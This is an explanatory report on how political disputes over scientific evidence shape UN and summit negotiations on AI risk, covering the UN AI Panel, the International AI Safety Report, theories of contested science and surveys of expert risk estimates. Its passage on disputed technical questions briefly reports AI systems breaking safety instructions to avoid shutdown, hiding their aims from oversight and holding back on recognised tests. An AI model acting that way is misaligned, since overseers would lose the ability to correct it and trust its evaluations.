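# Politicisation of science and its effects on international negotiations over AI risk

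## What politicised science means and where governments discuss AI risk

Governments have begun to negotiate over the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), but they disagree about what AI systems can do, how dangerous the systems are, and whose judgement on those questions should count. The last of these disagreements came to a vote on 12 February 2026 in the United Nations General Assembly, where each member state has one vote. The Assembly was deciding whether to appoint 40 experts to a new body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), which was to summarise AI research for governments. The US delegate called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The United States and Paraguay then voted against the appointments, and 117 states voted for them, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection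 Unit Members*. Less than six months earlier, the Assembly had created the Panel by consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

The Panel had published nothing when the delegates voted, so no one in the hall could have been disputing its findings. Whether the episode counts as politicisation of science depends on which of two meanings the term has.

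### Two meanings of politicisation

In the neutral sense, science becomes politicised when political actors promote competing interpretations of a scientific finding. A measurement has little political content until someone draws policy implications from it, and people with different interests will draw different ones. For example, the preliminary report that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released in July cited a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. A delegate who wants limits on AI can accurately quote the four-month figure, which implies eightfold growth in a year. A delegate who fears limits can just as accurately quote the seven-month figure, which implies a little over threefold growth, and add that software is only one kind of work.

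In the stronger sense, calling science politicised accuses someone of distorting a finding, suppressing it, or keeping it out of a text because of what it implies. Research on climate talks uses a related term, obstruction, which *Obstruction in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (2025) defines as efforts by powerful interests to slow or block climate policy or action. Obstruction only partly overlaps with politicisation, because a government can obstruct through procedure alone while accepting every finding presented to it.

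Real episodes often fit both meanings. De Pryck (2023) described how governments in the UN climate talks handled the sixth assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for them. The Like-Minded Developing Countries, a bloc in the talks, refused to call the report the "best available science", arguing that it had too many gaps. India complained that the IPCC's low-carbon scenarios left out equity. The parties settled by deleting the phrase. They also replaced a description of the report as the "most comprehensive and robust" assessment with a statement that it was more comprehensive and robust than the previous one. India's complaint was a rival interpretation. But the deletion lowered the standing of the whole report, including parts India had not complained about, and a reader of the final text alone cannot tell which motive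 produced it.

From here on the word carries only the neutral meaning, and distortion and suppression go by their own names.

### Four kinds of disagreement

Arguments about AI risk often fail to distinguish between uncertainty in the evidence, disagreement among experts, disagreement over values, and disagreement over which forum should decide.

Uncertainty is a property of the evidence, and experts can all agree that it exists. For example, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) acknowledged in the second *International AI Safety Report* that nobody knows yet whether AI will help attackers or defenders more in computer security. Disagreement, by contrast, arises when experts draw different conclusions from much the same evidence. Bengio and colleagues found economists divided in this way over jobs. Some expect new occupations to make up for the lost ones, while others think widespread automation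 could cut employment and wages significantly. More data may narrow such a split, but the split can persist as long as the two camps start from different assumptions about how an economy adjusts.

Data cannot settle a disagreement over values. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions in consultations before its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Compare the Cloud's *UN launches global AI governance dialogue, giving developing nations equal standing* reported that governments put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to acquire the skills, computing power and institutions that AI requires. Most other groups, including civil society, universities and companies, ranked safety first. Both sides could agree on the size of every risk and still want different agendas.

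On its face, the American objection in February was about the forum. In remarks quoted by the Inquirer, the US delegate told the Assembly that the United States would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes could influence. A government can hold that view and still accept everything the Panel publishes. It can also attack a forum because it expects to dislike the findings, and its vote alone is not enough to tell which is the case.

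Confusing these leads negotiators to try remedies that do not work. If a delegation objects to the body commissioning the research, another study from that body will not address the objection. Moving the talks to a friendlier venue does not help when the necessary data have not been collected.

### The disputed technical questions

Five technical questions recur when governments discuss frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. They stood roughly as follows in late 2026.

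- How fast are capabilities growing, and will the pace last? Charts from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI show the doubling time for software tasks falling from 6.6 months to 4.6 since October 2024, and by late 2026 leading systems often finished software jobs that take a skilled person a day or more. Bengio and colleagues nonetheless thought several paths to 2030 plausible, from a plateau to a sharp acceleration if AI begins to speed up AI research.

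- Could people lose control of AI systems? In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that existing systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in the relevant areas. By July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI judged current oversight unable to cope with systems that hide their aims, and it pointed to laboratory cases in which systems broke safety instructions to avoid a shutdown; how far such cases foretell the conduct of more capable systems in ordinary use remains contested.

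- How much does AI help someone who wants to make a biological weapon? Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices. Bengio and colleagues found it hard to judge how far material barriers still hold such people back.

- Will AI favour cyberattack or defence? Criminals and state-linked groups already use it, and in one competition that Bengio and colleagues cite, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, a skill that serves for repair as well as for break-ins. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI expects the balance to depend in part on how widely defenders adopt AI, especially those who protect critical infrastructure.

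- Can anyone rely on the tests? A model that has memorised published answers scores too high, and a model that recognises a test and holds back scores too low. Companies also design most of the safety tests for their own systems, and according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI government experts mainly receive the data that developers choose to share.

Doubt about the tests extends to everything else on the list, because researchers use tests to measure growth, dangerous knowledge and obedience to instructions. Governments on both sides can also use this doubt. One that wants restraint can cite the finding by Bengio and colleagues that dangerous capabilities could escape notice before release, while one that does not can cite their finding that test results often seem to overstate a system's practical usefulness.

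### The evidence dilemma

AI systems change faster than researchers can study their effects, which leaves governments with what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If governments act early, they may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious damage.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses the same term with a different emphasis. It says that policymakers need evidence to decide well, but that the evidence might come too late for the decision. This version leaves out the downside of acting too soon. Both versions describe the problem fairly, but a delegation that favours early rules will find the Panel's more useful, while one that opposes them will prefer to quote Bengio and colleagues on ineffective interventions. The Panel considers the dilemma serious but not insurmountable.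 Its suggested responses include tests that stay useful for longer as developers improve their systems, methods for examining a model's internal workings, and continued measurement after release, when people are using a system for real tasks.

Publication schedules give some idea of the lag. Bengio and colleagues' February 2026 report drew on evidence published before December 2025. The UN Panel's next annual report will inform a meeting in May 2027, ten months after its preliminary report. If the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will grow by a factor of 2.7 to 5.7 over those ten months. The Panel has started publishing shorter thematic briefs between its annual reports.

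Saying that "the evidence is not yet strong enough" involves a value judgement, even though it sounds purely scientific, because the strength required depends on whether the speaker is more afraid of a useless rule or of a disaster that a rule might have prevented. Two governments can therefore understand the same paragraph of an assessment equally well and still disagree in good faith about whether it calls for action.

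### Where governments discuss AI risk

Governments discuss AI risk mainly at the AI summits and the UN's Global Dialogue. Two groups of scientists, the UN Panel and the team behind the International AI Safety Report, write assessments for them. None of the four can impose rules on a state.

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and moved on to Seoul, Paris and, in 2026, India. Geneva will host the next on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). The host government chooses the guests and the theme. Attendees, mostly ministers, officials and company executives, can issue declarations and voluntary pledges, but these have no legal force.

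The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley meeting. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, the British government commissioned the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate members of an advisory panel. The list of nominators in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 edition includes China, India and the European Union but not the United States. Panel members comment on drafts but have no veto. The independent writing team decides what goes in, and Bengio bears ultimate responsibility. The report makes no specific policy recommendations.

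The UN Panel was set up more formally, by the UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Under the resolution, its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes the list and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The Panel must give governments one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, and it may not cover military AI. One co-chair comes from a developed country and one from a developing country. The current co-chairs are Bengio, who therefore leads both assessments, and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa.

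Governments do not approve the text of either assessment, whereas at the IPCC they must agree to every sentence of a report's summary, a procedure called line-by-line approval. Without that procedure, political influence has to come through other routes, such as the choice of experts, the limits of the mandate, or selective quotation of the finished report. The AI arrangement protects the authors, but it also lets a government more easily disown a sentence it never agreed to. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described a tension between governments' need for assessments attuned to political realities and scientists' need for freedom from political influence if their assessments are to be credible.

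The Global Dialogue is the political half of the UN arrangement. All member states may take part, alongside companies, researchers and civil society, for at most two days a year, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presents its report there. Delegations from 163 countries came to the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. This breadth matters to states outside smaller groups such as the G7. The Panel cites a count by the UN's trade and development body that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on governing AI. Joris de Mooij, in the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), argued that the Dialogue's breadth gives it legitimacy but also makes it hard to reach more than minimal agreement.

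The Dialogue's main product so far is a summary that its two co-chairs wrote in their own name. In it they acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance" (quoted by de Mooij in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI*, 2026). The second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task because its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea, must consult governments and seek agreement on "common understandings" about priorities. The result will feed into the September 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement in which governments first promised both the Panel and the Dialogue. At that review the General Assembly may also decide whether the two bodies continue on their present terms.

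## Theories of why governments dispute scientific findings

When governments meet in New York in May 2027 to look for "common understandings" about AI, they will interpret the same evidence differently. Scholars disagree about why this happens. Some blame gaps in the research, which better research would close. Others think more research makes the disputes worse. Still others blame companies that pay to cast doubt on findings, or think governments dispute findings because of what accepting them would cost. Most of this work concerns the environment, where treaties and scientific assessments have existed long enough to compare.

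### When experts agree

The most hopeful theory comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. *Introduction* (Haas 1992), the opening essay of a special journal issue, starts from the observation that politicians often do not know their country's interests on technical questions. Few ministers in the 1970s could have worked out for themselves what a refrigerant did to the upper atmosphere. They had to ask specialists, who then got a chance to shape the government's view of its own interests.

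Haas called a network of specialists an epistemic community if it had recognised expertise and its members shared values that gave them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging whether a claim is sound, and a policy project. Shared values distinguish an epistemic community from a profession. Economists as a whole are a profession, but Keynesians working on the same policies for the same reasons may form an epistemic community. It also differs from an interest group in its shared causal beliefs. Haas thought that if new evidence undermined those beliefs, the experts would withdraw from the debate, whereas an interest group would carry on.

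Expert networks gain influence when officials are uncertain, often after a shock, and look for advice. The experts interpret the problem, explaining who stands to lose and which options would fail. Some later take posts in ministries and international secretariats, where their view of the problem outlasts the crisis. If one network advises several governments, their policies should converge. Haas proposed to test this by comparing countries where a network was active with countries where it was not, and by comparing the same country before and after the experts gained access. If governments without the advisers adopted the same policies at the same time, the advisers made no difference.

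Haas's favourable case is the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported large losses over Antarctica. Governments agreed to cut CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and by 1990 they had agreed to phase them out. Haas argues in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) that atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials affected both the timing and the strictness of the rules. Their most important success was in influencing the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, because the shift by those two changed the situation for every other government and manufacturer.

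The membership of this community makes the case harder to judge. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a list based on Haas's work, includes Molina and Rowland, but also Richard Benedick, the State Department official who led the American negotiators. If the chief negotiator belongs to the community, the claim that the community influenced American policy is nearly circular.

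Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, objected instead that the ozone problem lent itself to a technological solution, which gave power to the companies able to supply one, and that accounts in which states set standards and industry adapts tend to miss this. Expert agreement and industrial substitutes both contributed to the treaty, so the ozone case alone cannot show which mattered more. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most research on epistemic communities had looked narrowly at groups of scientists, usually in single case studies. Such studies provide little evidence of how often united experts fail.

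Haas did not claim that experts always succeed. Some officials consult them to justify a policy they have already chosen, or to delay choosing one. He wrote that when the evidence is ambiguous and the experts have split into factions, politics tends to decide the outcome. Experts can also agree without getting governments to cooperate. In talks on international commodity arrangements, experts reached a new consensus that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the effort to coordinate collapsed.

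### When research feeds the argument

In *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, Sarewitz (2004) argued that nature is complicated enough for competent scientists to assemble true findings into quite different pictures of a problem, each of which suits somebody's interests. He called this an "excess of objectivity".

In one of his examples, oceanographers planned to measure global warming by timing sound waves across the ocean, and biologists feared the sound would harm whales. The US National Research Council studied the question and could neither confirm the harm nor rule it out. The oceanographers took the report as permission to go ahead, while the biologists took it as support for their objections. The two groups could reach different conclusions without distorting anything because they cared about different things, partly because of what their disciplines had trained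 them to study.

Sarewitz also argued that controversy produces uncertainty, as well as resulting from it. Yucca Mountain in Nevada was the proposed site for America's high-level nuclear waste, and its safety depended partly on how fast water moved through the rock. For more than a decade hydrologists put the rate at 0.1 to 1 millimetre a year, low enough for the site to meet safety standards. The Department of Energy sponsored this work and was also responsible for developing the site. Outside reviewers pushed it to dig a tunnel, where researchers found traces of atmospheric bomb tests in the water. Some water had therefore travelled 300 metres down in less than 50 years. Seven outside experts then estimated, with 95% probability, that the rate was between 1 and 30 millimetres a year. After two decades of study, the range was about 30 times wider than before.

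His theory predicts that as the stakes rise and more disciplines and institutions take an interest, the spread of expert estimates will grow, or at least not shrink. One of his own examples now counts against it. In 2004 he pointed out that the IPCC's range for the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, 1.5 to 4.5 °C, had not changed in more than two decades, and that a study outside the IPCC had produced a much wider range, 1.0 to 9.3 °C. In 2021 the IPCC's sixth assessment report narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4 °C, even though far more money and political attention depended on the answer by then.

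The ozone treaty looks like another counterexample. Sarewitz replied that the ozone problem was scientifically easier than most because one family of chemicals did most of the damage. Diplomats were also receptive to cuts before scientists had resolved the main questions, and DuPont had invented alternatives. All of this may be right, but if every case in which science helped is classed afterwards as an easy one, no case can count against the theory.

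Sarewitz proposed arguing about values first. He compared environmental disputes with the Florida vote count in the 2000 US presidential election, in which 537 votes out of almost six million separated the candidates. Experts could have studied the ballots and voting machines for years, but the courts ended the dispute in 36 days, and most people accepted the result without agreeing on the true count. In a shorter version for American Scientist, Sarewitz called scientific inquiry "inherently unsuitable" for helping to resolve political disputes. The comparison applies less well to disputes between countries, because Florida had a court whose ruling both candidates would obey, and governments negotiating over AI have no such court.

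### When someone pays for doubt

Sarewitz's account allows for all the scientists to be honest, but *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians of science Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes people who were not. From the 1950s onwards, American tobacco companies paid for research and publicity that kept the link between smoking and cancer looking unsettled. A handful of physicists, some of them veterans of Cold War weapons programmes, later helped to spread doubt about acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. They saw regulation as a threat to economic freedom. They did not have to win the scientific argument, because people who believe experts still disagree seldom demand expensive rules. Research reviewed in *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus* (Hai, 2025) supports this last point by showing that emphasising uncertainty can weaken public support for climate policy.

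People who manufacture doubt about scientific findings usually praise science as well. Demeritt (2006) quoted a speech in which Senator James Inhofe called climate change a "hoax" and promised to make decisions on "sound science", a phrase that both honest and hired sceptics can use.

If Oreskes and Conway are right, doubt about scientific findings should depend more on who faces regulation than on the evidence. It should appear when findings begin to threaten a product, come mainly from those who would lose money or freedom of action, and continue after specialists have largely agreed. The theory would be weakened if people with nothing at stake expressed just as much doubt, or if threatened companies stopped expressing doubt once the evidence was good. DuPont is a partial exception. It had a large CFC business to lose, yet it supported international limits in 1986, a year before the treaty.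 Haas also found that atmospheric scientists employed in industry stood by their findings against their company's immediate interests. Defenders of the theory can answer that DuPont expected to sell the substitutes.

The main difficulty is proving motive. Historians know what the tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced them to release their internal papers. Without such papers, outsiders have to guess, and the accusation is easy to make. Sarewitz noted that in the summer of 2003 two conservative think tanks published a book accusing mostly liberal causes of manipulating science, and that a month later a Democratic congressman, Henry Waxman, released a report accusing the Bush administration of the same thing. One of the think tanks was the George C. Marshall Institute, which features prominently in Oreskes and Conway's history. Their account also deals mainly with companies and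 individuals inside one country. It can explain a dispute between governments only if a company also persuades its government to raise the doubt in negotiations.

### Who defines the problem, and who takes part

Haas, Sarewitz, and Oreskes and Conway all take the problem as already defined. *Producing the Climate* (Allan 2016) examines how it came to be defined. In the 1950s, American state agencies, especially parts of the military, steered and sped up the growth of the geophysical sciences. As a result, diplomats later inherited a view of the climate based mainly on physics rather than living systems. In the 1990s, governments asked for studies of carbon sinks, such as forests that absorb carbon dioxide, and experts responded by adding new greenhouse gases and land-use practices to their account of the climate. Allan calls this mutual influence co-production. On Allan's account, Haas starts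 too late, because the experts who advise governments already think in categories that governments helped to create.

If Allan is right, the terms of a negotiation should change after states commission new kinds of measurement. But almost any mixture of political and scientific influence can look like co-production in hindsight, and the theory gives little idea of which government will dispute which finding. The sociologist David Hess, in an argument summarised in *Epistemic Rift*, objected that theories of this kind assume a steady exchange of state money for scientific expertise. That exchange broke down in American climate politics, where climate scientists faced direct suppression, industry backed contrarians, and the government cut research programmes.

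David Cash and colleagues argued in 2003 that an assessment must meet three conditions to change what decision-makers do. It must be salient, meaning that it gives a timely answer to a question they face. It must be credible, meaning that it is technically sound. It must also be legitimate, meaning that its users think the people who produced it treated their interests and values fairly. Efforts to improve one of these can damage another. If governments help to draft a report, for example, they may find it more legitimate while scientists find it less credible.

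One theory is that a government might reject a technically excellent report because it had no part in making it, but accept the same findings from a process that included it. The theory is wrong if governments accept whatever findings suit them, regardless of who wrote them. It is hard to test because researchers often discover that an assessment lacked legitimacy only when someone rejects it, and a government that dislikes a finding can always complain about the procedure. A fair test would be to ask governments what they think of the process before they see the results.

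### From whether to act to who pays

Haas expected better science to make agreement easier. Hai expects it to change what governments quarrel about.

Hai separates two conflicts in climate politics. Large polluters and the countries most exposed to damage disagree about how serious the problem is and how much everyone should do. The large polluters also disagree among themselves about how to divide the work, which is a distributional conflict, a dispute over who bears the costs of acting. Each side in this dispute can cite a true fact that favours its own position. China and India can point to the emissions that Britain and the United States have built up since industrialisation, while Britain and the United States can point to how fast emissions have grown in China and India.

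Scientific uncertainty gives exposed countries and polluters more to argue about, since each can choose the interpretation it prefers. But it helps rival polluters cooperate, because they can jointly stress how much is unknown instead of arguing over their shares, which reduces what they all have to pay. Once the science is firm, they can no longer do this, and they come into conflict. Firm science also adds to the conflict by making language that singles out one group of countries matter more, since the public is more likely to believe the science behind it.

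An example with invented numbers illustrates how the dispute shifts. Suppose a disaster would cost 100, and spending 5 would prevent it completely. Prevention is worth the money if the probability of the disaster is above 5%, because the expected loss is then more than 5.

Suppose an honest scientific report gives a probability of between 1% and 10% for a loss of 100 units, and preventing that loss would cost 5. A government that opposes action can quote 1% and object to spending 5 to avoid an expected loss of 1, while a government that favours action can quote 10% from the same report and recommend spending 5 to avoid an expected loss of 10.

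Then research narrows the estimate to 8%. The expected loss is 8, and if the damage would fall equally on two states, acting spares each of them an expected loss of 4. Neither can any longer say that acting is a waste of money, but they still have to divide the cost:

| Division of the cost | State A: benefit minus payment | State B: benefit minus payment | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 each | 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 | 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 | 3 |
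| A pays 4.5, B pays 0.5 | 4 − 4.5 = −0.5 | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 | 3 |

Suppose an agreement would benefit states A and B by 4 each and cost 5 in total. The joint gain is 3 however they divide the cost, but if A pays more than 4, it does better with no agreement. Both states gain only if each pays more than 1 and less than 4. Within those limits, every unit that one saves is a unit that the other pays, so each has a reason to promote research that makes the other look responsible for the problem.

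Haas is partly right about this example, since the two states learn from the better estimate that they have something to gain together. If research had narrowed the estimate to 3% instead, the expected loss would have been smaller than the cost of preventing it, and the case for acting would have disappeared, much as it did in the commodity talks.

One objection to Hai's argument is that science rarely becomes certain all at once. Sarewitz described climate policy as a chain of claims: emissions cause warming, warming makes extreme weather worse, and cutting emissions therefore reduces the damage. A government that can no longer doubt one claim can dispute the next, and need never argue about shares. Hai tested the theory on records of IPCC negotiations and described the evidence on the role of certainty as only suggestive.

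### What the theories predict for AI

AI differs from climate change in ways that matter for all of these theories. The science of AI risk is young, companies hold much of the evidence, and the United States and China lead in building frontier models.

Haas would expect politics to determine the outcome of negotiations while experts remain divided. He would expect the first international agreements to cover the particular risks on which specialists in several countries agree and have influence with their governments. Sarewitz would expect the range of respectable opinion to widen as economists, biologists and security specialists join computer scientists in the debate. If estimates of AI risk converged while governments moved towards binding rules, that would be strong evidence against his theory.

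Oreskes and Conway would predict that AI developers dwell on gaps in the evidence when they face costly rules. But Falkner's point about ozone, that a company able to supply the remedy may gain from regulation, also applies to AI. A developer that already has expensive safeguards might welcome rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford, which would give it a reason to play up the danger. Researchers could test this by comparing what each company says about the evidence with what a proposed rule would cost that company.

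Developers also decide much of what gets measured. Olugbade and McCarthy argued in *Governing Emerging Technologies Globally* that international science panels are inherently political and that the concentration of AI capabilities in private industry raises further questions of power. If Allan's theory carries over, companies will help define AI risk, as the American military once did for the climate, and governments will negotiate over what developers find easy to test. States have also helped define it by keeping military AI out of the UN Panel's mandate. Under Cash and colleagues' theory, governments that take no part in testing will distrust the results even when the tests are sound, and joint testing should reduce their objections even if the results stay the same.

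Nuclear arms control offers an encouraging precedent for talks between two rival powers. Adler (1992) traced how the ideas of American arms-control experts became the basis of the US position in talks with the Soviet Union, and then the starting point for the agreement limiting defences against ballistic missiles. These experts formed a national community of several factions with some shared views. AI experts may therefore be able to have an effect without complete agreement or colleagues in every country, though at least one of the two governments would still need to adopt their ideas.

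Strict limits on AI would burden the United States and China more than most countries, so Hai's theory predicts that the two would find it fairly easy to agree on cautious wording while the evidence is uncertain. States without frontier developers would push for stronger language. A joint statement stressing uncertainty would therefore be poor evidence of whether either country intended to act. As the evidence improved, the two would start to argue about who should slow down, who should open its laboratories to inspection and who should pay.

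This forecast depends on Hai's assumption that all governments share the same scientific uncertainty and none has private information, but that assumption may not hold for AI. A government may know things about its own country's AI systems that its rival does not, and its companies may know more still. Hai notes that in standard bargaining theory, private information makes talks more likely to fail. Uncertainty might then leave Washington and Beijing suspicious of each other, without the calming effect it has on large polluters. If both governments came to have the same good evidence, Haas would expect their positions to move closer together, while Hai would expect a sharper fight over shares.

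## Surveys of how far AI experts disagree

Haas argued that politics decides the outcome when experts split into factions. If he is right, negotiators need to know how badly AI experts are split. Yoshua Bengio, who leads both of the assessments written for governments, suggested in February 2026 that AI may differ from climate science in how far its experts agree. He said AI researchers do not always agree on what to expect "or even how to interpret the science that exists", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026).

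### The chance of catastrophe

The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high numbers. Between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025).

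The results also depend heavily on who answers. Before a Harvard event on AI risk began, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the extinction question, and their mean answer was 50.5%.

Well-known individuals differ more widely still. The guesses collected in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) range from 0% (Yann LeCun) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky). *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) includes some newer ones from current and former employees of leading AI companies. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% and gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if governments neither regulate AI nor coordinate a slowdown. These three figures aren't directly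 comparable because their time frames and conditions differ. Williams's assumes no new policy, so a government could accept it and still expect people to survive if governments act.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, tried to make experts' answers comparable. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts about 24 risks in a three-round Delphi study, in which the experts could read one another's anonymous reasons between rounds and revise their answers. Each expert rated only the risks within their expertise. When the experts assumed that governments and companies would carry on as usual, their average estimate of the chance that a risk would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. That estimate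 fell to 12% when the experts assumed "pragmatic" efforts to reduce the risks.

Estimates of the risk depend heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues define one as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to something intangible such as democracy. Forecasting tournaments that used a much higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for 2030. A delegate could therefore cite a respectable source for saying that experts put the risk at one in five, or at less than one in 250.

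The averages also hide disagreement. The 95% confidence interval around the 21.5% figure, from 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how precisely the survey measured the panel's average, and individual answers could lie far outside it. When all the experts named the three risks that worried them most, only 26.8% picked the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks. They agreed much more on who should act. For most risks, the panel reached consensus that the developers of general-purpose AI bore high responsibility, and it rated governments, regulators and standards bodies about as high. This does not settle which government should pay, the question over which Hai expects the sharpest conflict.

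### When advanced AI might arrive

Arguments about urgency often depend on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, and AGI has no agreed definition. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026 it defined AGI as a commercial system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

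The institute also reported the experts' typical forecast as a 25% chance of arrival by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The gap between those dates shows how unsure a typical expert is, rather than how far apart optimists and pessimists are, and an expert who would not be surprised by either date has no firm position for others to dispute.

The institute had trouble with a similar question in an earlier survey. It asked panellists what share of the panel would eventually choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress as the best description of events up to 2030, and it reported the answers as probabilities. But a panellist could be certain that 20% of the panel will choose "rapid" while thinking rapid progress almost impossible. The institute revised its report after critics objected, according to readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. The 2026 question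 avoids the problem because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

Experts have also tended to underestimate short-term AI progress, so their median forecast may be a poor guide even when they agree closely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, in a late 2025 survey, AI results on difficult tests had already outpaced what most panellists expected. In the 2026 survey, the median expert thought that the best system would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80% success by the end of the year, but did not expect eight-hour tasks at that success rate until 2030. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

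In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI, TechSpot reported. AAAI invited its whole community to take part, and 475 people did. About two-thirds were academics and 19% worked in corporate research. The 76% figure may be based on fewer than 475 answers, because respondents chose which topics to take questions on. Just over 55% answered those on reasoning, and 31% answered those on robots and other physical AI.

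The AAAI result is also weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive than it seems. Developers change their methods as well as adding computing power, so someone can doubt that current approaches will suffice and still expect AGI soon. The survey also came out in March 2025, before any of the systems that appeared in 2026. Despite their doubts about scaling, respondents were still concerned about danger. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 77% preferred AI systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits to the direct pursuit of AGI when asked to choose a priority.

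### Who holds which view

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. A system could meet this definition long before it could do every office job cheaply.

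| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

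Safety researchers' answers differed widely from everyone else's, but they made up only about 9% of the sample, and most came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Their averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. The industry averages are consistent with a group of 14.

Academics and industry staff barely differ. This counts against the idea that industry researchers play down danger because their employers face regulation, although a sample of 14 people is too small to rule it out. Industry respondents were slightly more likely than academics to call the risks overstated, but they also disagreed more strongly with the idea that safety work wastes time. Hubinger and Williams gave their high estimates while working at companies that regulation would affect. However, people who speak out are not a random sample of a company's staff,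 and Falkner's work on ozone shows that some firms gain from regulation.

Field's own explanation is unfamiliarity. He found that 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term better were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The difference looks larger in another comparison, where 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people, thought we could always turn AI off, against 41% of the rest.

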